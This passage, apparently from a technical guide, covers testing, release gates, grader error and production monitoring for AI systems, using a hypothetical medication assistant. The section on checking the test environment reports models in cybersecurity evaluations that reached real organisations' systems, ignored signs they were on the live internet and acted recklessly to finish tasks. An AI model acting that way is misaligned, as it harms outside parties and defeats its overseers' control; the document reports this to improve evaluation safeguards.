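After an evaluation is interrupted, Inspect can keep the answers it already has and match them to questions by ID. This saves time and money, but if the IDs are numbers assigned automatically and someone has shuffled the questions, old answers can be matched to the wrong questions. Inspect detects only some kinds of shuffling.

The log is also an incomplete record of the system under test. By default, it keeps the raw request and reply only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. It shows whether the test code had uncommitted changes, but not what they were. For a rented model, it may include only a general-purpose name.

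### What AI companies automate

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine of the policies address how often to run evaluations, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment.

Testing a model only after a new training run no longer catches every change. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it could improve its models more often than before, sometimes without a major new training run. To keep up, it had built a growing suite of automated evaluations, while continuing with expert-led "deep dives". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the policy, describes the deep dives as less frequent than the automated evaluations.

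In its system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the model's test results, OpenAI describes a set of automated tests called Production Benchmarks. It introduced them because its models had come close to the top score on earlier tests. The new questions come from cases that existing models handled badly, so the error rates are much less useful as estimates for ordinary use. OpenAI also runs these tests without the safeguards that surround the model in the product. For the medication assistant, a result like this would be relevant to C1, the claim about the model, but not to the filter in C2. It would be a poor estimate of the everyday rate in C1, but a good way to check whether a new version handles hard questions worse than the old one.

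Anthropic has partly automated the open-ended probing that red-teamers do. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third party's summary of an Anthropic system card, describes 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 scenarios written by people. An investigator model writes the users' messages and invents the results of tool calls, and it can rewind a conversation to try something else. A separate model then scores the behaviour on about 30 dimensions. People still choose where each conversation starts, but it can then branch in ways nobody planned.

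The clearest commitment to testing every change is for Claude Code, a product built around a model. After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic said it would run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to the product's system prompt, and would test the effect of removing individual lines. It also promised a longer trial period and a gradual release for changes that might make the assistant less capable.

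### A quality gate over more than 20 releases

Maiorano studied a release gate, a rule that allows, blocks or refers a release depending on test results. The system under test was a marketing chatbot in development, with eight specialised agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests ran whenever developers merged a change into the main version of the code, for a total of 38 runs over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases. The median run took just under seven minutes. The main set of questions grew from 59 to 133, and running all 133 took about 13 minutes.

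The gate scored each build on task success, memory of earlier turns in a conversation, speed, safety, and whether answers that needed a source cited one. A build that met all five targets received PROMOTE. A build that narrowly missed a target received HOLD so that engineers could investigate, and one that scored far below a target received ROLLBACK.

The first two runs ended in ROLLBACK because only half of the answers that needed a source had one. Both had a task success rate of 100%, so a gate that checked only task success would have passed them. The other 36 runs ended in PROMOTE.

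Maiorano reports that no promoted build was later rolled back, and takes this as a sign of stability. This is weak evidence, because the gate being evaluated also produced the outcome. The chatbot never left staging, a private copy of the system for testing, so customers couldn't report problems the gate had missed. The results would look the same if every promoted build had shared a fault that none of the five scores measured.

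The safety score in particular provides little information about the releases. It was 97% in all nine runs with 59 questions, 96% in all eight runs with 106, and equally constant for every other set size. Only changes to the questions, not to the software, coincided with a change in the score. Perhaps no release affected safety, or perhaps the tests could not detect the effect.

Maiorano compared the gate with outside judgements. Two people and another language model graded 60 answers without seeing the gate's results. The gate had failed 20 of these answers, 16 of them for being too slow, which nobody can tell from the text, so some disagreement was inevitable. But the language model also rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, for problems such as invented product features and replies that stopped partway through. The two people agreed with each other on 83% of the answers,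 but with the gate on only 67% and 63%.

The published pseudocode for the gate also mistakenly treats a low number as a failure for all five scores, including response time, where lower is better. Because all 38 runs were fast enough, it would have blocked every one of them, so the real gate evidently works differently. This mistake is easy to spot because it blocks everything, but one that let every slow build through could go unnoticed for a long time.

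### How a missing test can look like a pass

Suppose the medication assistant's 600 questions run as two jobs, 300 about adults and 300 about children, and the children's job never starts. If the pipeline calculates the rate from the results it finds, it gets no dangerous answers out of 300 and passes. The rule attached to E1 in the data version of the case would catch this because it requires at least 600 answers. A rule that only required "dangerous = 0" could pass even if the results file were empty.

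Zhang (2026), in *Omission-Safe Conditional Contracts for Evidence-Closed CI Qualification*, studied this problem in GitHub Actions, a CI service. A workflow file lists the jobs and the conditions for running each one, and an archive records the jobs that did run. Zhang wrote 45 cases by hand, 14 that software should authorise and 31 that it should reject, and compared several ways of working out which jobs were necessary.

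| How the software decides which jobs were necessary | Wrongly authorised, out of 31 | Wrongly blocked, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles the list from the workflow file | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuilds the list from surviving records | 12 | 2 |
| Assumes a job was unnecessary if its condition is unknown | 3 | 0 |
| Requires every job every time | 1 | 5 |

A list of required jobs rebuilt from surviving records can't reveal a missing record, because it omits any job that left none. If the children's job left no record, the list omits it and shows only jobs that passed. The workflow file still includes the children's job, so a list compiled from that file shows the gap.

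Duplicate records cause a related problem. If two records have the same name, the software can't tell which one belongs to the required job, so it should block the release. But if one of them disappears, the other looks like a certain match. Zhang's method fixes an inventory of the records at the start, so a record stays listed even if its contents go missing. In a real run with 12 jobs, Zhang withheld the contents of every possible combination of records, 4,095 in all, and the software refused authorisation each time.

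Zhang designed the 31 cases to include such faults, so 12 out of 31 is not an estimate of how often real pipelines make this mistake. The strict method is also hard to satisfy. When Zhang tried it on 160 past runs from six software projects, it authorised none of them because the archives did not establish which version of the workflow had run. A team using the method would have to record that version at the time of the run. The method also cannot detect a record that someone left out before making the inventory.

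Some tests may not have run even if every job succeeds, and Zhang makes no claim about the individual steps inside a job. If the children's job finds an empty question file and exits without an error, CI can mark it as successful. The pipeline can catch this by comparing the question IDs in the evaluation log with the expected IDs. Checking that the log contains 600 questions isn't enough, because a faulty script could include the adult questions twice.

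### Checking the test environment

A test can run to completion under conditions that differ from those the safety case describes. In 2026, Anthropic found that this had happened in tests of its models' hacking ability. Each test gave a model a fictional target and a piece of hidden information to retrieve. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but in some tests built by an outside partner, a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Several models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

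Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the misconfiguration at the time, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 past test runs, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. That search missed some transcripts. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and reported that a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious.

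Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and had acted recklessly to complete their tasks. Its pre-release tests had not revealed such severe behaviour. None of the cybersecurity exercises in those tests had combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added an exercise that combines the two.

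Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the environment's isolation before every evaluation, and to monitor each run with software that can end it. Partners should also confirm that each task can be solved, since a model that can't reach its intended target will often look for another way to finish. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than say that it has no access, which may be false.

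The claim that "the test environment has no internet access" therefore needs its own evidence in a safety case. A pipeline can gather some of it by attempting a harmless outside connection before each run, stopping if the connection succeeds, and saving the result with the scores. The medication assistant's tests similarly assume that the test system uses the same dose database as the live system. If the test system uses last year's copy, 600 good answers only show that the assistant works with last year's doses. The pipeline could compare the two databases' version numbers before each run and, if they differ, exclude the result from the evidence for C1.

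## Statistical rules for blocking or allowing a release

A valid run with no missing jobs produces 600 graded answers. The simplest decision rule is to release the new version if none of them is dangerous.

### Testing against a fixed limit

Suppose every answer has the same probability *p* of being dangerous, independently of the others. The chance that *n* answers are all safe is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which a clean result would be a one-in-twenty fluke. Setting the chance to 0.05 gives

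upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If all 600 answers are clean, the bound is 0.498%, just under the 0.5% limit in C1. One dangerous answer among the 600 raises it to about 0.79%, which blocks the release even though the measured rate is 0.17%. To pass with one dangerous answer, the team would need about 950 answers.

The rule often blocks good models. If the true rate of dangerous answers is 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, the chance of seeing none in 600 answers is 0.999^600, or 55%, so the gate blocks the model almost half the time. A larger test reduces this problem because the team can allow some dangerous answers. If it allows up to four in 2,000 questions, a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes about 95% of the time, while one at the limit passes only about 3% of the time.

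### Comparing the new version with the old

A version can pass a fixed limit and still be much worse than the one it replaces, so catching this takes a direct comparison of the two. If the old model gives dangerous answers 0.05% of the time and the new one 0.3%, the new one gives dangerous answers six times as often, but it still has about a one in six chance of giving none in a test of 600 answers.

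Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, distinguish three rules for such a comparison. *D* is the estimated change in the score, and is positive when the new version is better. The margin ε is the largest fall the team will accept, and the standard error σ is the typical size of the random error in *D*. For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.645.

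| Rule | Release if | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | *D* ≥ −ε | The measured fall is within the margin |
| No detected harm | *D* + *z*σ ≥ −ε | The data do not show that the fall exceeds the margin |
| Non-inferiority | *D* − *z*σ ≥ −ε | The data show that the fall is within the margin |

In their example, the new version is clearly worse. Its true change is −0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10, so *z*σ is 0.1645. The no-detected-harm rule releases the version if *D* is at least −0.2145. Since *D* varies around −0.20, the probability of this is 0.558. The non-inferiority rule requires *D* to be at least 0.1145, which is more than three standard errors above the true change and has probability 0.00083. The point-estimate rule releases the version with probability about 0.07.

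The no-detected-harm rule also rewards poor testing. If the team uses a quarter as many questions, the standard error doubles to 0.20 and the chance of releasing this bad version rises to 81%. Under the non-inferiority rule, that chance stays below 1%.

A non-inferiority rule often blocks good versions when the test is small. With a standard error of 0.10, a version exactly as good as the old one passes only 13% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires a standard error of about 0.02, which takes 25 times as many questions. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they retrained small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In one experiment, further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, but every candidate they proposed for release failed the gate, which had only 35 to 37 test images per digit and a margin of three percentage points. When a candidate fails, their procedure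 keeps the old version in service.

### Using the same questions for both versions

A comparison is also unreliable if the questions change between versions. In the marketing chatbot project, the task success rate fell by a statistically significant amount, which Maiorano attributes to harder questions that developers had added.

Using the same questions for both versions also reduces the noise, provided the analysis is paired, meaning that it compares the versions question by question. Suppose the old version answers 50 of 1,000 hard questions badly and the new one 60, so *D* is −1 percentage point. An analysis that ignores the pairing gives a standard error of about 1.02 points. But if 45 of the bad answers are to the same questions, the versions differ on only 20 questions, 5 that only the old version answered badly and 15 that only the new one did, and the paired standard error is about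 0.45 points. With a margin of 2 points, *D* − *z*σ is −2.7 without pairing, which blocks the release, and −1.7 with it, which allows it. The release passes even though the paired data show fairly clearly that the new version is worse, because the fall is smaller than the margin.

Some of the remaining noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated this "prediction noise" from "data noise", which comes from having picked one set of questions and not another. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the prediction noise. Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show how much the two techniques help with typical pairs of models:

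| Analysis | Smallest difference that counts as significant |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired and averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging is often worth the extra computation. But averaging can't replace new questions, because a team that removes all the prediction noise knows precisely how the model does on those 164 problems and still has to allow for the problems it didn't test.

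A team can check its noise estimate by comparing two independent samples from the current version, which should show no difference beyond the stated error. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. When Kaplan's instrument detects no change, it also reports how large a change it could have missed. A finding of no regression is much less reassuring if the test could have missed a five-point fall.

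### Questions that are not independent

The formula for E1 counts 600 independent trials. If the team wrote 100 questions and reworded each one five times, the answers to the six versions of a question will tend to be right or wrong together. If they always agree, there are only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 2.95%, about six times the limit.

Kaplan's tests use six wordings of each question, and the analysis treats the question, not the wording, as the unit. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports simulations in which standard errors that allowed for clusters of related questions were on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive ones, depending on the size of the clusters and how strongly their questions were related. A team would get a standard error 2.1 times as large if it had fewer than a quarter as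 many independent questions. The medication assistant's questions could form clusters in less obvious ways, for instance if 50 of them concern paracetamol and the model gets one fact about it wrong.

### Labelling only the disagreements

If two versions give the same answer, that answer can't make one better than the other, whether or not it is right. Nobody has to grade it to compare them. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, builds a release test on this fact. Both versions answer the same live questions, and software counts how often they differ. If the score for each question is either right or wrong, then

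|true change in accuracy| ≤ rate of disagreement.

If the versions disagree on fewer than 1% of questions, the new one can't be more than one percentage point worse. Software can check this without human labels. If they disagree more often, people label a sample of the disagreements.

Balachandran replayed data from 715 pairs of image, text and document classifiers. With a margin of one percentage point, 56% of the tests of harmless updates ended in approval without any labels. When the versions disagreed too often to approve the update without labels, the median test needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for a method that labelled every question. The sampling rule may use anything known before labelling, but not the outcome. If staff choose answers to label because users complained about them, the guarantee no longer holds.

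The method doesn't carry over directly to the medication assistant. It assumes that identical predictions have identical scores, which is true of classifiers, but two versions of a chatbot will word almost every answer differently. Balachandran's language-model tests were also classification tasks, and the guarantees exclude open-ended text scored by a judge. The operator could extract the recommended dose from each answer and compare only the doses, but this would miss a new version that gives the right dose and omits the warning about liver disease.

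### How often a gate makes mistakes

Large regressions are easy to catch, but small ones can be hard to distinguish from chance variation. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a gate tested on 60 support tickets from each of two datasets. Deleting key safety rules from the prompt cut the share of answers that followed policy by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the gate blocked both versions. It also blocked a subtler change that lowered policy compliance by two points on one dataset and routing accuracy by one point. Two points is about one ticket in 60, and the scores of an unchanged version might vary by that much.

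Smaller regressions are a better test of a gate. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe one that an Italian IT consultancy uses to assess clients' systems. It uses a beta-binomial model, which represents uncertainty about a pass rate as a probability distribution. If *k* of *n* cases pass, the distribution is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*), which narrows as *n* grows. The software draws possible pass rates for the old and new versions and calculates

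ρ = P(new rate < old rate − δ),

the probability that the new version is worse by more than the margin δ, which is three percentage points by default. In the stricter of its two published settings, the gate releases the version if ρ is below 0.4, blocks it if ρ is at least 0.8, and otherwise sends it to a person.

The team simulated 1,000 comparisons for each of five test sizes, from 20 to 200 cases, and compared the gate with the point-estimate rule.

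| True change | Released by point-estimate rule | Released by beta-binomial gate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 29.3–41.8% | 22.2–35.1% |
| None | 56.3–82.1% | 51.4–76.2% |
| 5 points better | 76.7–99.8% | 71.5–99.4% |

The gate does better than the simple rule on regressed versions but still releases a fifth to a third of them. It also stops a quarter to a half of unchanged versions. In the more lenient setting, where review starts at 0.5, it releases 29.8% to 43.9% of regressed versions and is sometimes worse than the simple rule.

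The 0.4 threshold explains much of this, because it allows a release even when there is a 39% probability that the new version is worse by more than the margin. Non-inferiority at 95% confidence corresponds roughly to a threshold of 0.05. With 200 cases and the same margin, a normal approximation suggests that a 0.05 threshold would allow the release of between 1% and 2% of the regressed versions but only about 22% of the unchanged ones, so changing the threshold does not make up for having only 200 cases.

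Zeloni and colleagues also treat the two runs as independent even when they share questions, and call this conservative because it overstates the uncertainty. This is only partly right, because the extra uncertainty pulls ρ towards one half, which can change either a release or a block to a review.

### Running many tests at once

A full suite may test twenty things, such as children's doses, drug interactions and answers in Polish. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting harm and the tests are independent, an unchanged version has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of raising at least one false alarm. Engineers will soon ignore the alarms if most releases trigger a false one.

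The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. In another simulation, Mandujano Reyes compared four equally good models in all six possible pairs. At least one comparison wrongly showed a difference in 19% of the simulations without the correction and in 4% with it. Six independent uncorrected tests would have given 26%, but comparisons that share models are correlated. When six real models were compared on 1,497 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, five of the 15 differences looked significant before correction and three did afterwards. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, an open-source tool for these calculations, to apply a similar correction to nine models' published scores on an older benchmark, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

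In a release gate that uses the no-detected-harm rule, however, the correction makes harmful versions more likely to pass, because each test then needs stronger evidence to detect harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated a version whose performance fell slightly more than allowed on one group of questions and improved on all the others, with 512 questions per group. The corrected rule released this version 92.7% of the time with one group and 99.7% with 32 groups. A non-inferiority rule that required every group to pass released it in 2.6% of trials with 32 groups. That rule needs no correction to protect users, because a harmful version is released only if it passes a test it should fail, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

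Requiring a release to pass every test can also block safe versions. If a safe version has a 90% chance of passing each of twenty independent tests, it passes all of them only 0.9^20, or 12%, of the time. To get a safe version through 80% of the time, the team would have to raise the chance of passing each test to about 99%, which takes more questions in every group. Merging groups would require fewer questions, but it could hide a regression on children's doses in an average dominated by adults.

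Testing many candidates is a separate problem that does need a correction. A developer might try 100 versions of a prompt and release any that passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the margin allowed. Applying an uncorrected 5% test to each led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% threshold by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. A team can also choose its favourite on one set of questions and test only that candidate on a fresh set.

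### Trying again after a failure

Rerunning a failed test raises the chance of releasing a regressed version, much as testing more candidates does. With 100 cases, the beta-binomial gate released about 30% of regressed versions. If a team reran the test on fresh cases until such a version passed, the chance of release within three attempts would be 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. Reusing the same cases makes the attempts less independent, so the chance rises more slowly. If the log shows only the last attempt, reviewers cannot tell from it that the test was rerun.

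Pooling all attempts is better than discarding the failed ones, but it still raises the chance of wrongly passing a model. Suppose the medication assistant gives one dangerous answer in 600, and the operator asks 600 more questions and finds none. One in 1,200 gives an upper bound of about 0.4%, which is below the 0.5% limit. But because the operator asks for more data only when the first result is bad, a model right at the limit passes about 5.7% of the time instead of 5%. The increase is small for one extra look but grows with each further look.

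Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, study AI systems that keep revising an answer until a checker approves it. They prove that an incorrect answer will eventually get through if the chance of a false pass at every check stays above some fixed level, however small. To limit this risk, they use an e-process, a running score of the evidence against the assumption that the system is unsafe. The score starts at 1, and if the system is unsafe, its expected value never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, an unsafe system's score therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often it is checked.

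Here is one way to build such a score for C1. The assumption to disprove is that the dangerous-answer rate is at least 0.5%, and the team hopes that the true rate is about 0.1%. Each result multiplies the score by its probability at 0.1% divided by its probability at 0.5%:

- A safe answer multiplies the score by 0.999/0.995, or about 1.004.
- A dangerous answer multiplies it by 0.001/0.005, or 0.2.

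The score starts at 1 and reaches 20 after 747 safe answers in a row, about 150 more than the fixed test requires. Each dangerous answer adds about 400 to the number of safe answers needed. However, the operator can check the score after every answer, stop as soon as it reaches 20, and continue after a failure without increasing the risk.

Balachandran's release test also allows continuous checking. Its 95% interval excluded the true change at some point in only one of 4,290 replays. Balachandran also simulated changing traffic, which breaks the method's assumptions. In those simulations, the interval excluded a moving average of the change in 6.4% of runs with gradual traffic changes and 15.9% of runs with sudden bursts. Periodically restarting the calculation largely fixed the problem but discarded older data.

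If a product has 50 harmful updates over its lifetime and each has a 5% chance of passing, two or three will get through on average. Instead of allowing the same 5% every time, a team can set one error budget for all future releases and give each release a smaller share than the last. Balachandran shows that the number of labels needed grows only slowly as the shares shrink, because it depends on the logarithm of the permitted error.

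### Correcting for an imperfect grader

All these calculations take the grades as correct. Suppose a language model grades the medication assistant, and it catches 80% of dangerous answers (its sensitivity) but also flags 2% of safe ones (its false-positive rate). If the true rate of dangerous answers is 0.5%, the grader reports

0.005 × 0.80 + 0.995 × 0.02 = 0.0239,

or about 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate. It flags about 14 of the 600 answers, of which two or three are really dangerous. Even a perfect model would have about 12 flags and fail a gate that requires none.

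If both error rates are known, a formula from epidemiology recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the medication example, the corrected rate is (0.0239 − 0.02)/0.78, or 0.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language-model graders, estimates their error rates from answers that people have also graded, and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. In one of its examples, with a grader that is right about 90% of good answers and 70% of bad ones, about 200 human-graded answers produce an interval ten percentage points wide. That might be adequate for comparing chatbots on general quality, but it is far too wide to check a limit of 0.5%. If the false-positive rate in the medication example were 2.3% instead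 of 2%, the corrected rate would fall from 0.5% to about 0.1%.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a release test. They convert the limit on dangerous answers into a limit on flags, again 2.39% here, and then lower that second limit to allow for uncertainty about the flags and the grader. If the grader marks 10,000 answers, and people have checked it on 1,000 safe answers and 100 dangerous ones, the limit falls to about 1.6%. A model that never gave a dangerous answer would still have about 2% of its answers flagged, so it would almost certainly fail. Just to raise the limit to 2%, people would have to check the grader on about 6,000 safe answers, ten times as many answers as they would need to check if they tested the model without the grader.

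Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which an automated grader beats human grading alone. This grader meets that condition if the limit is 25% and the true failure rate is 20%, but falls far short at a limit of 0.5%. They also warn that their approximations become less accurate when failures are rare.

For rare dangers, a pharmacist could instead check every answer that the grader flags. This removes the false positives, so the only remaining errors are the dangerous answers that the grader misses. If the grader catches 80% of dangerous answers, a limit of 0.5% on the true rate becomes a limit of 0.4% on the confirmed rate. Meeting that limit requires 748 answers with none confirmed as dangerous, of which the pharmacist reads about 15 instead of 600. But if the grader catches only half of the new model's dangerous answers, the same result supports a weaker limit of 0.8% on the true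 rate. Measuring the grader's sensitivity requires a collection of dangerous answers, and the available ones probably came from an older model.

A grader may judge one version of a model more accurately than another, which can make the more dangerous version look safer. Suppose the old version gives dangerous answers 2% of the time and the grader catches 90% of them, while the new version gives them 3% of the time, in subtler language, and the grader catches half. Ignoring false positives, the measured rates are 1.8% for the old version and 1.5% for the new. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. On biology questions, graders were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for another, and applying the same correction for grader error to both models produced a confident conclusion that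 the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's accuracy separately for each model before sharing a correction between them.

The choice of grader can matter more than the number of questions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models grade 141 answers from a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and adding questions does not reduce that part. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in the two studies where Messing calculated the shortfall, one of them on safety. Using three graders and three wordings of the grading prompt roughly halved the standard error, at nine times the cost.

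Kaplan, by contrast, found that most of the noise came from the tested model, not the grader. The two results are compatible because Kaplan used the same graders before and after each change, so a consistently harsh grader would affect both scores equally, whereas Messing's figures include the uncertainty from the choice of grader. As long as a fixed grader's errors stay the same, they therefore matter less for comparing versions than for checking an absolute limit such as C1.

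An inaccurate grader can also produce convincing output. Zeloni and colleagues tested whether two older OpenAI models could tell when an answer departed from its source documents. The cheaper model always returned valid scores with plausible explanations, but given one faithful and one unfaithful answer, it would rank them correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The better model would do so 78% of the time overall, but between 62% and 88% depending on the subject. Under their release gate, a grader can block releases only after people have checked it on the client's own material, and changing the grading model triggers a new check.

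### Choosing the margin

Statistics can't determine how much worse a new version should be allowed to be. The operator has to decide that, and the decision is harder to avoid when the margin is expressed as consequences instead of percentage points. Suppose the medication assistant answers 100,000 dosing questions a month. A margin of 0.1 percentage points allows the model to give up to 100 more dangerous answers a month. If the filter still catches 90% of them, up to ten more reach users.

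A small margin needs a large test. For a paired comparison, the number of questions needed to give an equally safe version an 80% chance of passing is roughly

*n* = *d* × (2.49/ε)²,

where *d* is the share of questions on which exactly one version gives a dangerous answer. If *d* is 0.2% and the margin is 0.1 percentage points, *n* is about 12,000. Widening the margin to 0.5 points would cut this to about 500, which the operator could manage with the existing questions. But a margin of 0.5 points is as large as the whole limit in C1. Choosing it because it suits the test set would settle a safety question by the size of the testing budget. Zhang and colleagues require the team to fix the margin before looking at the results of the release test, since otherwise it can always find one that the new version passes.

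Small losses within the margin can also add up. Twelve monthly releases could each lose 0.1 points and pass, leaving the assistant 1.2 points worse after a year. Comparing every release with one fixed reference version prevents this, as does capping the total loss allowed in a year. The limit in C1 would also catch the decline eventually, but only after the assistant had used up its whole safety reserve.

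Choosing the confidence threshold also requires a value judgement. Suppose releasing a regressed version does *R* units of harm and needlessly stopping a good one does *S*. If ρ is the probability that the version has regressed, releasing is the better choice only if ρ*R* is less than (1 − ρ)*S*. A threshold of 0.4 suits a bad release that is 1.5 times as harmful as a needless delay, and a threshold of 0.05 suits one that is 19 times as harmful. Zeloni and colleagues justify their caution by comparing a consultant's wasted time with an incident in production, which seems much more than 1.5 times as harmful.

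Wrongly allowing a release and wrongly blocking one also affect different people. If the gate passes a dangerous version of the medication assistant, a child may get the wrong dose, and the parents had no say in the threshold. If it blocks a safe version, the operator pays for the delay and the extra testing. An operator that considers only its own costs will therefore tend to set the threshold too leniently. But keeping the old version can also put patients at risk, if it has a dangerous error that the new one corrects or the supplier is about to withdraw it. The safety lead has to weigh that risk against the risk of release.

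## What production testing and monitoring can show about safety

A release gate tests the medication assistant on questions the operator chose, so the operator has to monitor live traffic to learn whether the safety case still holds when the public asks its own questions. Software teams already have routines, known as MLOps (machine learning operations), for running machine learning systems in production. They developed these routines mainly to keep services running and predictions accurate, so the results need an extra step before they can support a safety claim.

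### The practices and the claims they support

Data validation checks incoming data against written rules. A rule for the dose database might require every entry to have a unit and a value between fixed limits. The rule would catch a missing unit, but not a switch from milligrams per dose to milligrams per day if the numbers stayed within the limits.

Tests of the training pipeline run every stage on a small sample, from collecting the data to loading the finished model. They can also check for "training/serving skew", where the software calculates the same input differently in training and in live use, for example by recording a child's weight in kilograms in one and pounds in the other.

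Drift detection compares recent inputs or outputs with a reference set. In a shadow run, the new version receives copies of live questions, but users see only the old version's answers. A limited rollout, or "canary", sends a small share of users to the new version first. Automatic rollback restores the old version when a measurement crosses a threshold.

| Practice | Safety claim it can support | Missing step |
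|---|---|---|
| Data validation | The dose data follows the written rules | Checking that the values are medically correct |
| Training pipeline tests | Each stage runs and passes on its data intact | Testing whether the resulting model is safe |
| Drift detection | The questions have not changed much in the ways measured | Linking a change in questions to dangerous answers |
| Shadow run | The new version answers current questions safely | Grading the answers, and finding out how users act on them |
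| Limited rollout | A bad version reaches few people at first | Auditing enough answers to detect a rare harm |
| Automatic rollback | The operator can restore the old version within a stated time | A trigger that responds to harm, and evidence that the old version is safer |
| Response times and complaint counts | The service is running | A measurement of harm |

Suppose the assistant answers 25,000 dosing questions a week and the operator sends 5% of them to a new version, which therefore answers 1,250 in its first week. If one answer in 2,000 is dangerous, there is a 54% chance that none of the 1,250 is, so the operator can infer little about the rate from a week without one. The partial rollout still limits the damage, because a full release would have produced about 12 dangerous answers in the same week.

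A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence of safety. If one answer in 2,000 were dangerous, about 50 people a month would receive one. If each had a 1% chance of noticing and reporting the mistake, the operator would get no complaints in 61% of months. Fast responses aren't evidence of safety either, because a system can give a wrong dose quickly.

### From the ML Test Score to current practice

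In 2017, Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google published *The ML Test Score*, a list of 28 tests for judging whether a machine learning system is ready for production. The list has four sections of seven tests each, covering data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so a system with 7, 7, 7 and 1 scores 1. A score above 5 counts as exceptional.

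The team interviewed the maintainers of 36 Google systems. No test was used by more than 80% of the teams, and the check for training/serving skew was among the least used, although skew had caused production problems for many of them. One team realised during its interview that it could not have detected bad predictions confined to a single country, even though its service was worldwide. The checklist helped teams find such gaps, but its tests cover accuracy, reliability, privacy and fairness, so the medication assistant could get full marks before anyone had defined a dangerous answer.

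Monitoring has since expanded to cover systems that generate text. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, 39 of them tool websites. Newer tools grade live answers with a language model, block answers that break a policy, and record each step an AI agent takes. They can also assess document retrieval separately from answer generation. For the medication assistant, this would help an engineer tell whether a wrong dose came from retrieving the wrong leaflet or from misreading the right one.

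There is little evidence of how well these methods work. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live production. None of the 94 sources covered the whole system, from the incoming data to the effects on users.

A second review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), found a similar gap in 44 studies that try to turn principles such as safety, fairness and accountability into working parts of a production system. Many propose designs or prototypes, but few report long-term use. The designs also tend to cover isolated parts of the job, and rarely connect live monitoring to a record of how the model was made, a responsible person and evidence of compliance. In one study the review describes, a phishing detector's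 monitoring system detected drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. This shows how quickly the system detected drift, but the operator would still need to know whether the drift mattered.

The choice of the 44 studies depended partly on judgement. Two reviewers independently decided which full papers to include, and their agreement score was 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled disagreements by discussion, but another team might have chosen a noticeably different set.

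### What a drift alarm means

One common measure of drift is the population stability index. It sorts inputs into groups and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

over all the groups. Suppose questions about children rise from 20% to 40% of the total. The index is 0.2 × ln 2 + (−0.2) × ln 0.75, or about 0.20, which is enough to set off many alarms.

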